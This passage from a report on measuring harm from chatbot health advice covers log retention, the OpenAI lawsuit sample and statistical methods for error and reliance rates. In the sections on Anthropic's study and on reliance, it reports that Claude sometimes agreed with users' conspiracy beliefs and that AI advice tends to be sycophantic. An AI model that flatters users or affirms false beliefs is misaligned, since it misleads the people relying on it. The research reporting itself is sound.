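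The news organisations also wanted a sample of the older conversations that OpenAI still had. They asked for 120 million, and OpenAI proposed 20 million, drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024, with names and other identifying details removed. OpenAI later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations relevant to the lawsuit, arguing that more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case.

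Wang ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that even conversations containing none of the publishers' text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. He found that the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality rules gave users enough protection.

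A study of health advice would also need the seemingly irrelevant conversations, because calculating the share of wrong answers requires counting the right ones too. If health came up in 5% of the sampled conversations, roughly its share of ChatGPT messages in January 2026, the sample would hold about a million health conversations. Health researchers can't use them, though, because the court's rules restrict the logs to the lawsuit. The sample also leaves out conversations that users deleted before OpenAI drew it, and nobody could match the remaining ones to hospital records because the names have been removed.

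### Privacy against measurement

People can still be identified from records after their names are removed. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at The New York Times traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia, using her searches about her town, her relatives and her ailments. A chatbot conversation can reveal far more, because people describe their circumstances in full sentences and paste in letters and test results.

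Hackers can steal such conversations from any company that keeps them, and a lawsuit can force the company to hand them over, as OpenAI's users discovered. People may also leave out important details, or not ask at all, if they fear that a question about abortion or illegal drugs will stay on record for years. The logs would then be less representative, and the advice might get worse too.

But once the logs are deleted, nobody can check the chatbot's answers. A company that deletes its logs can truthfully say it knows of few cases of harm. Deletion can also hurt the people harmed, because the conversation may be their only proof of what the chatbot told them. Scott Winters's lawyers have that proof, but the doctors in the bromide case did not.

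One compromise is for companies to keep a random sample of conversations and delete the rest. If a chatbot has 10 million health conversations a month, keeping one in 1,000 would leave 10,000 to review. If reviewers found wrong advice in 5% of those, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4.6% to 5.4%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

Keeping a random sample of one in every 1,000 conversations would be nearly useless for studying rare errors. If a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a month and one in 100,000 contains a potentially fatal answer, there are 100 such conversations, but the sample has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The sample would also be little help in warning people, because the company would have deleted the other 999 of every 1,000 conversations. The company would also have to choose the sample before users can delete anything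 and refuse some deletion requests, or the sample would have the same gaps as the surviving logs.

Another compromise is to keep totals and delete the conversations behind them, as SB 243 does with crisis referrals. This is much better for privacy, but someone has to decide in advance what to count. The breast-screening reviewers could recount the missed invitations under other definitions only because the women's records still existed. A company that kept only the total couldn't recount its cases under a new definition.

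A random sample is therefore the more useful of the two for measuring errors. When users delete their chats, a company could have doctors judge a sample of them during the 30 days before they disappear, and keep only the judgements. Strangers would still be reading messages that users had tried to erase, so the company would at least have to tell users in advance.

None of this would show how many people acted on the advice, because most users have no reason to tell the chatbot what they did. The table shows which of the four steps (asking, getting a wrong answer, acting on it and suffering excess harm) each kind of record can reveal.

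| Rule or practice | Systems covered | Record | How long | Steps it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk AI, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Event logs, perhaps without the conversation | At least six months | Asking; a wrong answer only if the log includes the text |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots, with reports from July 2027 | Yearly number of crisis referrals | No period set | None directly |
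| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots open to under-18s, from July 2027 | Conversations indicating self-harm or a risk of it, after certain events | At least three years | Asking and a wrong answer; sometimes acting and signs of harm |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Business messages and records of orders | At least three years | Asking, a wrong answer and acting; part of the evidence for harm |
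| OpenAI's consumer policy, late 2025 | Ordinary ChatGPT accounts | Whole conversations | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Asking and a wrong answer; acting or harm only if the user mentions it |
| OpenAI's zero-retention contracts | Approved API customers | Nothing at OpenAI, though the customer may keep a copy | Not applicable | None from OpenAI |
| The 2025 preservation order | Most ChatGPT accounts and ordinary API customers | Logs that OpenAI would have deleted | Until the court allows deletion | Asking and a wrong answer, but only for use in the lawsuit |
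| The 20-million-log sample | Consumer ChatGPT, December 2022 to November 2024 | Conversations without identifying details | As the court directs | Asking and a wrong answer, but only for use in the lawsuit |

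## Estimating the rate of wrong answers from incomplete logs

If enough conversations survive, an investigator can estimate the error rate by drawing some at random and having doctors judge the answers. Rare errors, unreliable graders and deleted conversations make this difficult. If no conversations survive, the investigator can only ask the model similar questions, which gives much weaker evidence.

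### Rare errors in a random sample

Suppose doctors judge 10,000 randomly chosen health conversations and find five dangerous answers, a rate of 0.05%. The margin-of-error formula used for polls is unreliable with so few cases, but an exact calculation gives a range of about 0.016% to 0.117%. If the chatbot has 10 million health conversations a month, that range corresponds to about 1,600 to 11,700 conversations with a dangerous answer.

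If the doctors find no errors, the poll formula gives an interval of zero width, as if they had proved that none exist. A better method is to find the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding no errors. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random conversations contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. So if the doctors find no errors in 10,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 dangerous answers a month. Researchers at OpenAI used the same arithmetic for a sample of 100,000, where a true rate of 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

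The limit applies to all the conversations sampled, which may not be the group that matters. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six authors work. Clinicians read 600 random conversations and found none in which Ash failed to offer crisis resources to someone who needed them, so the upper limit is 0.5% of all conversations. But only six of the conversations involved suicide or self-harm. Ash offered the resources in all six, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in such conversations. A wider search of 20,000 conversations, in which software chose the ones for clinicians to read, found three failures.

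A rate per conversation also differs from the share of people who got a bad answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their chat histories, which contained 15,555 health conversations. An AI grader rated about one in five of these high-risk, but more than half of users in each country had received at least one high-risk response. To count the people misled, an investigator has to know which conversations belong to the same person. The simplest way to do this is to sample users instead of conversations and read everything each user asked.

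### Correcting for a fallible grader

Doctors can't read a million conversations, so researchers often use an AI model as the grader. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right answers that it leaves unflagged. The flags are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

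Rearranging this gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which dates from 1978 and was designed for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 3% of 10,000 conversations. The formula gives an error rate of 0.01 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3%. Of the 300 flags, about 100 are real errors and 200 are false alarms, and the grader has missed about 25 more errors. The estimate falls to zero if the specificity is 97%, because false alarms alone would produce 300 flags, and rises to 2.5% if the specificity is 99%.

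An investigator therefore has to know the specificity very precisely, so doctors have to check many right answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that allows for uncertainty about both the grader and the sample. If doctors had measured the grader's accuracy on 500 right answers and 100 wrong ones, a simple version of that interval would run from zero to about 2.9%. Having the AI grade another million conversations would hardly narrow it, but having doctors check 5,000 right answers instead of 500 would narrow it to between 0.6% and 1.9%.

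When the formula gives a negative number, researchers usually report zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did in a study of scientific peer review. Such a zero means only that false alarms could account for all the flags.

The correction also fails when the grader is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the result becomes unstable when the correction's denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 55%, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate moves the estimate by almost seven points. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, describes a grader that recognised only about a fifth of the problem patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from such a result.

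Even the doctors' verdicts are uncertain. *SAFE-Teen* (2026), a study of how chatbots handle teenagers' mental health, had three clinicians independently rate each of 30 conversations. Their agreement was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In 46 of 658 judgements, all three chose different categories. A grader's sensitivity therefore partly measures how well it agrees with one particular panel.

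The verdict can also depend on how much the grader knows about the user. Advice to fast may be harmless for most people but dangerous for someone who mentioned an eating disorder in an earlier chat. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave their grader the health details users had revealed in earlier conversations, the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points.

Their figures can't be corrected with the formula, because nobody measured the grader's sensitivity or specificity against doctors. One author read 128 conversations flagged as high-risk and found a concrete fault in each, which is reassuring, but the check wasn't blind. Nobody did a similar check of the conversations rated safe. Their "one in five" is best read as the share of conversations that were flagged.

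### Deleted conversations

Deletion has little effect on the estimated error rate if it is unrelated to the content of the conversations. A company that keeps a random half of its conversations has a smaller sample, but the error rate should be about the same. However, users choose what to delete, and the topic may influence their choice.

Suppose people have 100,000 health conversations in a month, 20,000 of them about sexual health. They delete 60% of the sexual health conversations and 10% of the others, leaving 8,000 and 72,000. Doctors find wrong answers in 6.5% of the surviving sexual health conversations and 1.5% of the rest, which works out at 2% of all survivors. But sexual health makes up only 10% of the surviving conversations, compared with 20% of the original ones. Reweighting corrects for this by restoring the original proportions:

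0.2 × 6.5% + 0.8 × 1.5% = 2.5%

This works only if the company kept a count of conversations by topic and if, within each topic, the deleted answers were wrong as often as the surviving ones. The second condition is an identifying assumption, which means that the data cannot test it but cannot determine a single error rate without it.

The assumption could fail in either direction. Researchers at OpenAI found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's rules for model behavior. If annoyed users delete more, the surviving logs will make the chatbot look better than it was. But people may also keep bad answers because they like them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude gave a higher share of thumbs-up ratings to conversations in which Claude risked distorting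 their beliefs.

An investigator can calculate the lowest and highest possible error rates without assuming anything about the deleted conversations. In the example, users deleted 20% of the conversations, and 2% of the remaining answers were wrong, so the known errors make up 0.8 × 2% = 1.6% of all the original conversations.

- If every deleted answer was right, the overall rate is 1.6%.
- If every deleted answer was wrong, it is 1.6% + 20% = 21.6%.

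The gap between these bounds always equals the share deleted, so reading more of the surviving logs cannot close it. (Sampling error pushes both ends out a little further.)

It is hard to believe that every deleted answer was wrong, so a milder assumption may be more useful. If deleted answers were at most three times as likely to be wrong as surviving ones, the upper bound falls to 1.6% + 0.2 × 6% = 2.8%. The overall rate would reach 5% only if 17% of the deleted answers were wrong, and doctors who know the topic can say whether that sounds plausible.

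All of this requires knowing how many conversations are missing, including those that researchers lacked permission or the means to study. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. It used only those from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, and it left out any with file attachments. In a study of health advice, excluding attachments would remove every conversation in which someone uploaded a photo of a rash or a page of test results.

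### Asking the model again

If the answers are missing, an investigator can put the questions to the model again and grade the new replies. *Deployment Simulation* describes a similar method that OpenAI uses before releasing a model. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has the new model write another. Across four releases in the GPT-5 series, this gave useful estimates of how often each model would show undesirable behavior after release. OpenAI had real conversations and the model it wanted to test, but someone investigating past harm may have neither.

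If the company has retired the version that gave the advice, a newer version's answers are weak evidence of what the old one told users, because the newer one may avoid the old mistake. Even if ChatGPT now warns people not to replace table salt with bromide, the man who was poisoned may have received no warning.

An investigator also can't assume that the old version was worse and treat the new version's error rate as a minimum for the old one. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the share of conversations rated high-risk rose with each generation from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 in only two. Changes in what people asked may explain some of the rise. Open-weight models are easier to investigate because anyone can keep a copy of the exact version.

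Even with the right version, a few attempts may not reveal a dangerous answer. If the model gives one on 5% of attempts, someone who asks 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it. It takes about 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to estimate how often it happens.

The investigator also needs the rest of the conversation. A user may have spent ten messages explaining a diet before asking about salt, and some chatbots carry details over from earlier chats. A tester who types one clear question into a new account may get a very different reply. Hiring people to act as patients doesn't fully solve this. Reiter points out that real patients care much more about the answer and probably have their own knowledge and preconceptions.

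### Anthropic's study of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues had access to more real logs than all but a few outsiders can get. They drew about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude at random from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out those with little relevance to the study, and a stronger one graded the roughly 110,000 that remained. To protect privacy, no person read the conversations.

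The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. They found a severe risk of false beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. Severe risks of the other two kinds were rarer. About 5% of health and wellness conversations carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind.

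The paper also looked for signs that the risk had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief because of Claude. In 0.018%, there were signs that the user had acted against their own values, such as by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The paper describes these figures as likely lower bounds, because people may never return to the chat to report what happened, or may never realise that anything went wrong.

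With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small. The 95% interval around 0.076% runs from about 0.072% to 0.080%. The grader is a much bigger source of doubt. About 1,140 of the 110,000 conversations that passed the screening, or 1%, were rated severe. If the grader wrongly rated 1% of the 110,000 as severe, false alarms could account for the entire figure.

The published check of the grader was too small to rule this out. A person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, and the grader chose the same level 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Even if the grader had made no mistakes on those 50, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6% by the rule of three. The detailed summaries of the flagged conversations make it unlikely that most were false alarms, but Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. The screening step also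 missed real cases, removing about 12% of moderate and severe ones in a separate test.

Deleted logs also limited the study. Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers had to use conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down to look for a trend over the previous year. The share of these conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose over that year, but they couldn't tell whether this was because Claude had changed, its users had changed, or different people had started leaving ratings.

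None of these figures is the error rate for Claude's health advice. The grading instructions exclude ordinary task failures such as wrong calculations, so a miscalculated dose might not count. Anthropic has since let three outside research groups use the same kind of privacy-preserving tool to study their own questions in its logs. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) acknowledges that grading errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations.

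### Why test questions give different rates

Audits, in which researchers write the questions themselves, often produce much higher figures. The best known recent audit appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 questions about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance to each of five chatbots. Two experts rated the 250 answers and found 49.6% problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic, according to HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). An answer was problematic if it could plausibly lead someone without professional guidance to an ineffective treatment or to harm.

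According to the publisher's summary, BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the questions were meant to push the chatbots towards misinformation. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but the researchers acknowledge it may have overstated how common bad answers are. A smaller audit of newer models, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, covered a type of wrist injury. Eight of the 44 answers contained inaccurate or misleading information, but none met the definition of potentially harmful advice.

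| Source | What researchers graded | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Random Claude conversations on any subject | Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Donated ChatGPT health conversations | A safety score of 3 or below out of 7 | 21% to 26%, depending on the country |
| Wrist injury audit | 44 answers to researchers' questions | Any inaccurate or misleading statement | 18% |
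| BMJ Open audit | 250 answers to deliberately difficult questions | Problematic answers | 49.6% |

These rates differ so much partly because the researchers counted different things. Even for the same set of answers, the rate depends on the definition. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues classed 5% to 13% of answers as unsafe but 21.6% to 43.2% as problematic.

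The choice of questions matters just as much. The grader rated 33% to 48% of the donated ChatGPT conversations about symptoms or existing conditions as high-risk, compared with 8% to 12% of those about general health information. An audit could get a result near the top or bottom of this range by using only one kind of question. The form of the questions can have a similar effect. In the BMJ Open audit, 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers were to open-ended questions, so a test with more yes-or-no questions would probably have found fewer.

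The failure rate in a test of emergencies is especially easy to mistake for the rate across all health questions. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite a test in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergency cases. If one health question in 200 concerned an emergency (an invented figure), these failures would affect about 0.26% of all health questions. Estimating the number of people affected would require the real share of emergencies, which the test was not designed to measure.

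An investigator could reweight an audit to match the mix of topics in real use, as with deleted logs. This helps only if the test questions resemble what people ask about each topic. In OpenAI's tests, replaying ordinary conversations predicted the behaviour of new models better than replaying conversations chosen to provoke bad behaviour.

Public collections of chats can sometimes stand in for a company's private logs. OpenAI found that error rates on one such collection, WildChat, predicted the rates in its own traffic surprisingly well. WildChat worked less well for Anthropic when outside researchers used it to test their grading questions. People use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes than they use Claude, and some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading results on Claude's logs.

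Studies of real patients using a chatbot avoid the problem of invented questions, but they are usually small. Reiter describes a trial in which 100 patients used a Google system before a medical appointment while doctors monitored the sessions. The doctors never had to stop a session, though in three cases they added safety information or corrected minor errors. By the rule of three, the true rate of sessions that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

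## Estimating how many people acted on the advice

Once investigators know how many answers were wrong, they need to know how many people followed them. Logs rarely show this, because most conversations end before the user does anything. If someone reads that a rash will clear up by itself and closes the app, the log is the same whether they waited a month or saw a doctor that afternoon.

Sharma and colleagues found some users in Claude's logs who had adopted false beliefs and then filed documents, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret.

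The estimate requires the reliance rate for wrong answers, which is the share of people given a wrong answer who acted on it. Most published figures give the reliance rate for all answers. Since most answers are right, those figures mainly describe how people treat good advice.

### What people say they did

The most directly relevant survey is small. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 300 people from several countries in May 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They excluded three who failed an attention check. Of the remaining 297, 63 had used chatbots for health information in the past year. Thirty of those 63 said they had followed the advice, and 12 said they had cross-checked it.

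The paper gives these as 48.4% and 19.4% of 63, but 30 out of 63 is 47.6%. Both percentages match a base of 62, so one person probably skipped the question. The difference is small compared with the sampling error, which gives the 48.4% figure a 95% interval of about 36% to 61%.

A bigger problem is that the 48% is a share of people over a year, not a share of answers. Someone who asked 20 questions and followed one answer counts the same as someone who followed all 20. If each person had asked ten questions and had a 6.4% chance of following each answer, 48% of people would have followed at least one. Following an answer can also mean making a trivial change. A third of the chatbot users had asked about diet and a third about fitness, so some may only have eaten more vegetables.

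People who have just had a long conversation report more reliance. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later said they had followed its advice. That figure also doesn't separate good advice from bad.

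National polls have better samples, but they ask about something slightly different from whether people acted on the advice. In KFF's March 2026 poll, which drew mostly on SSRS's panel, 42% of people who had used a chatbot for physical health advice (plus or minus six percentage points) did not see a doctor afterwards. They made up about 12% of all American adults and 21% of those under 30. But some of them may have ignored the chatbot too, and some people who did see a doctor may already have taken the wrong dose for a week.

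In late 2025, Gallup came closer to measuring an action by asking whether AI advice had stopped people from seeing a provider they "otherwise would have seen" (West Health-Gallup, *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). The question is limited to one action in the last 30 days and covers what the person would have done without the advice. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that 14% of recent users said yes. Some of them were probably right to stay home, since 19% of users said AI had helped them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure.

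Raynes and Maese project the 14% to 14 million adults, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's other figures. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) says over 66 million adults have used AI for health advice, and 14% of 66 million is about 9 million. Reaching 14 million would require 100 million recent users. The question had 2,407 respondents, or 43% of the 5,660 people surveyed, which also suggests a group larger than a quarter of adults. Perhaps the group included people who had only read AI summaries in search results. The 14% is safer to quote than the 14 million.

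Commercial surveys can give far higher figures. eHealth, a company that helps Americans find health insurance, surveyed more than 1,000 people, about half of whom had asked AI for medical advice. Fierce Pharma's *AI medical advice changes care decisions of most users* reported that almost two-thirds of these users had acted on the advice without consulting a doctor, and that 36% had decided not to seek care because of it. The 36% is more than twice Gallup's figure, probably in part because Gallup asked about only 30 days.

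| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and Bickmore | 62 chatbot users | Following health advice in the past year | 48% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | People who had talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes | Following its advice | 75% |
| KFF, March 2026 | 407 users of AI for physical health | Not seeing a doctor afterwards | About 42% |
| West Health-Gallup | 2,407 recent users | Skipping a visit in the past 30 days because of AI advice | 14% |
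| eHealth | About half of more than 1,000 people | Acting without consulting a doctor | Almost two-thirds |

None of these figures is the reliance rate for wrong answers, and averaging them would not produce it.

### Where surveys go wrong

People forget small decisions, such as waiting another day before calling a doctor, which lowers the estimate. They also misdate memorable ones, which raises it, because answers about the past 30 days then include some events from six weeks ago. They may not know that AI was involved, because many search engines now put an AI summary above the results.

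People who don't reply to the survey may have behaved differently from those who do. Someone who is ashamed of having followed bad advice may ignore the survey, while someone who is angry about it may be keen to answer.

Surveys also miss people who have died, but this changes the estimated reliance rate only slightly if deaths are rare. Suppose 1,000 people receive a wrong answer, 400 act on it and ten of those 400 die. If every survivor replied accurately, a survey would find that 390 out of 990 had acted on the answer, or 39.4% instead of 40%. It would still miss all ten deaths.

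The most serious problem is that people often don't know the advice was wrong. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 11% of users said AI had recommended something they thought was unsafe, 68% said it hadn't and 20% weren't sure. The 11% noticed a problem, which probably made them less likely to follow the advice, so the people who matter most for this estimate are those who noticed nothing. KFF found in June 2026 that most people who use AI for health information are confident they can tell true information from false, and suggested that this may be why few of them check it.

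Asking people whether they have followed wrong advice won't work, because they may not know it was wrong. The man who replaced salt with bromide would presumably have said no for most of the three months he was doing it. People can report what they did in a survey, but someone else has to judge whether the AI's advice was wrong.

### Watching what people do with wrong answers

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know which answers were wrong. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study of the public using chatbots for medical decisions. In 2024 the researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, each describing a patient at home with symptoms. Participants had to choose one of five levels of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice.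 Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did better than the people using the models at naming conditions and about as well at choosing care.

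Part of the problem was that participants left out symptoms, so the models had less information. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and many participants didn't include it in their final answer, which shows that people don't adopt everything a chatbot tells them.

For estimating reliance, the important question is whether they reject the wrong suggestions more often than the right ones. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct. The share of wrong conditions therefore fell only from 66.0% to 61.3%. If all the listed conditions came from the chatbot, a wrong suggestion was about 82% as likely as a right one to reach the final answer:

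(61.3 ÷ 66.0) ÷ (38.7 ÷ 34.0) = 0.82

This figure is rough because participants could also think of conditions themselves. It also concerns diagnoses, and someone who believes a wrong diagnosis can still make the right decision about seeing a doctor.

An older experiment found a similarly small difference. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 96 people read medical questions with answers from doctors or an AI model, without being told which. They imagined being the patient and rated how likely they were to follow the advice, from 1 to 5. The average was 4.00 for AI answers that a panel of doctors had judged accurate, 3.85 for less accurate AI answers and 3.68 for doctors' answers. These differences could be due to chance. The scores also can't be converted into a percentage of people who would act, and the less accurate group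 included answers that doctors had merely doubted.

### From a scenario to real life

Both experiments used imaginary patients, so they show what people choose when nothing is at stake. For this reason, Reiter excludes the Oxford study from his evidence on real-world harm. Bean and colleagues chose written cases to limit the risk to participants, and acknowledge that they could not reproduce the urgency and stress of real symptoms.

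It isn't clear which way using hypothetical scenarios biases the results. Someone in real pain may go to hospital whatever the chatbot says. But someone who is afraid of a diagnosis or the bill may be glad of an excuse to stay home, even though they might choose an ambulance in a scenario, where the choice has no consequences for them.

Even real users' stated intentions can be a poor guide to what they do. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared three versions of a chatbot that coached people to exercise. Users expressed the strongest intention to follow the advice with one version but walked the most steps with another. Only 13 people finished the study and the differences in intention were tiny, so the result is more a reason to be careful with stated intentions than evidence about chatbots.

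A better approach is to record what patients do. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a field experiment with real patients, checked whether they turned up for their appointments, bought the medicines their doctors prescribed and completed the tests. Access to a chatbot made no material difference to whether they followed their doctors' recommendations, although 84% of the users who answered a survey rated it very helpful. The experiment measured compliance with doctors, so it doesn't show what share of patients acted on the chatbot's advice. But it does show that researchers can measure behaviour without relying on patients' memories.

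AI models worked badly as a cheaper substitute for people when Bean and colleagues tried them. The simulated patients did better than the human participants and varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right level of care either every time or never.

### Why multiplying the averages can mislead

Without a direct measurement, the share of exposures in which someone acted on a wrong answer can be estimated by multiplying the error rate by the average reliance rate, but only if people were just as likely to follow wrong answers as right ones. Statisticians call this condition independence. Suppose 5% of answers are wrong and people act on 48% of all answers (Yun and Bickmore's figure, treated here as if it were a rate per answer). Under independence, someone acted on a wrong answer in 2.4% of exposures.

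The two averages alone allow a much wider range. Out of 1,000 answers, 50 are wrong and people act on 480, so they could be acting on anywhere from none to all of the 50 wrong answers.

| Wrong answers followed | Right answers followed | Share of all exposures with a wrong answer followed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 480 of 950 (51%) | 0% |
| 24 of 50 | 456 of 950 (48%) | 2.4% |
| 50 of 50 | 430 of 950 (45%) | 5% |

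All three rows have the same error rate and the same average reliance. The share can't exceed 5%, because only 5% of answers are wrong. It can be zero because people ignored 520 answers, and all 50 wrong ones could be among them. The minimum rises above zero only when the error rate and the reliance rate add up to more than 100%.

A larger survey of the same kind wouldn't help, because almost all the answers it averages over are right, and the average therefore shows very little about reliance on wrong ones. In the table, reliance on wrong answers rises from 0% to 100% while reliance on right answers falls only from 51% to 45%.

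Independence can also fail when people treat right and wrong answers alike. Suppose 90% of questions are routine, with 3% of answers wrong, and 10% are about worrying symptoms, with 23% wrong. The overall error rate is still 5%. If people follow 44% of the routine answers and 84% of the answers about symptoms, overall reliance is still 48%. But the share of exposures in which someone follows a wrong answer is

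0.9 × 3% × 44% + 0.1 × 23% × 84% = 3.1%

If people instead followed 50% of the routine answers and 30% of the answers about symptoms, the figure would be 2.0%. Investigators should therefore estimate both rates separately for each type of question where the data allow.

People may follow wrong answers less often, because some errors look odd or contradict the label on the packet. According to *Tailored to you* (2026), people seldom adopted moral advice when the AI justified it badly, a finding summed up in the title of Landes, Francis and Everett's paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. Bean and colleagues also saw some users steer a conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes. Only 4% of the recent users in Gallup's survey strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information.

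But many errors don't look odd. In the BMJ Open audit, chatbots answered confidently and with few caveats, according to Medical Brief's *Poll shows 50% of AI health query answers are problematic*. They declined to answer only two of the 250 questions. One participant in the Oxford study explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident". *Tailored to you* describes research finding that AI advice is more sycophantic than advice from people, meaning more likely to flatter users or agree with them. Someone who hopes a lump is harmless may readily believe a chatbot that agrees. If the error arose because the user left out a symptom, the answer will fit everything the user described, so it may look sensible.

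Wrong reassurance is also easy to act on, because it requires doing nothing. According to West Health, 27% of recent users turned to AI partly because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 21% because they didn't have time to make an appointment. These people may need little persuading to stay home.

An investigator can turn these arguments into a range by assuming a value for k, the reliance rate for wrong answers divided by the rate for right ones. If e is the error rate and r the average reliance rate, the share of exposures in which someone follows a wrong answer is

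e × k × r ÷ (1 − e + k × e)

With the same 5% and 48%, the Oxford ratio of 0.82 gives 2.0%. If people are half as likely to follow wrong answers as right ones, the result is 1.2%, and if they are one and a half times as likely, it is 3.5%. The experiments suggest that k is probably not far below 1 for ordinary errors. It could be quite different for dangerous advice to real patients, so an investigator should report the whole range.

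### Following up a random sample of users

The best way to measure reliance on wrong answers is to connect each answer with what the user did next. A chatbot company could do this in four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of users who ask health questions, with their consent, and save those conversations before anyone can delete them.
2. Have doctors judge the answers without knowing what the users did.
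3. Contact the users two or three weeks later and ask what they did about the problem, without hinting at whether the answer was right.
4. Compare the reliance rates for right and wrong answers.

Luettgau and colleagues used a similar schedule, following up with participants two to three weeks after the conversation. Researchers should ask about particular actions, such as whether the person took a medicine, stopped taking one or cancelled an appointment. With further permission, they could check the replies against pharmacy or appointment records.

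Suppose the company samples one answer from each of 10,000 users, and doctors find that 500 of the answers are wrong. If 150 of those 500 users (30%) reply, and 60 of the 150 acted on the advice, the estimated reliance rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 32% to 48%. This estimate would be far better than anything available now, but it assumes that the 350 people who didn't reply acted on the advice at the same rate as those who did. The true rate could be anywhere from 12%, if none of the 350 acted on the advice, to 82%, if all of them did.

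Interviewers can narrow this range by choosing some of the non-respondents at random and trying much harder to reach them, with phone calls and payment. If they reached all 50 people in such a sample and ten had acted on the advice, they could estimate that 20% of the 350 non-respondents had acted on it, or 70 people. Adding the original 60 gives 130 of the 500, which lowers the estimated reliance rate from 40% to 26%.

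The design has an ethical problem, because a doctor who sees that a chatbot has told a user to double a dangerous dose can't wait three weeks to find out whether the user did it. The company would have to warn the user at once, which would change the behaviour the study is meant to measure. Researchers could still ask what the user had done before the warning, but they would miss anyone who would have acted later.

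### Asking about embarrassing behaviour

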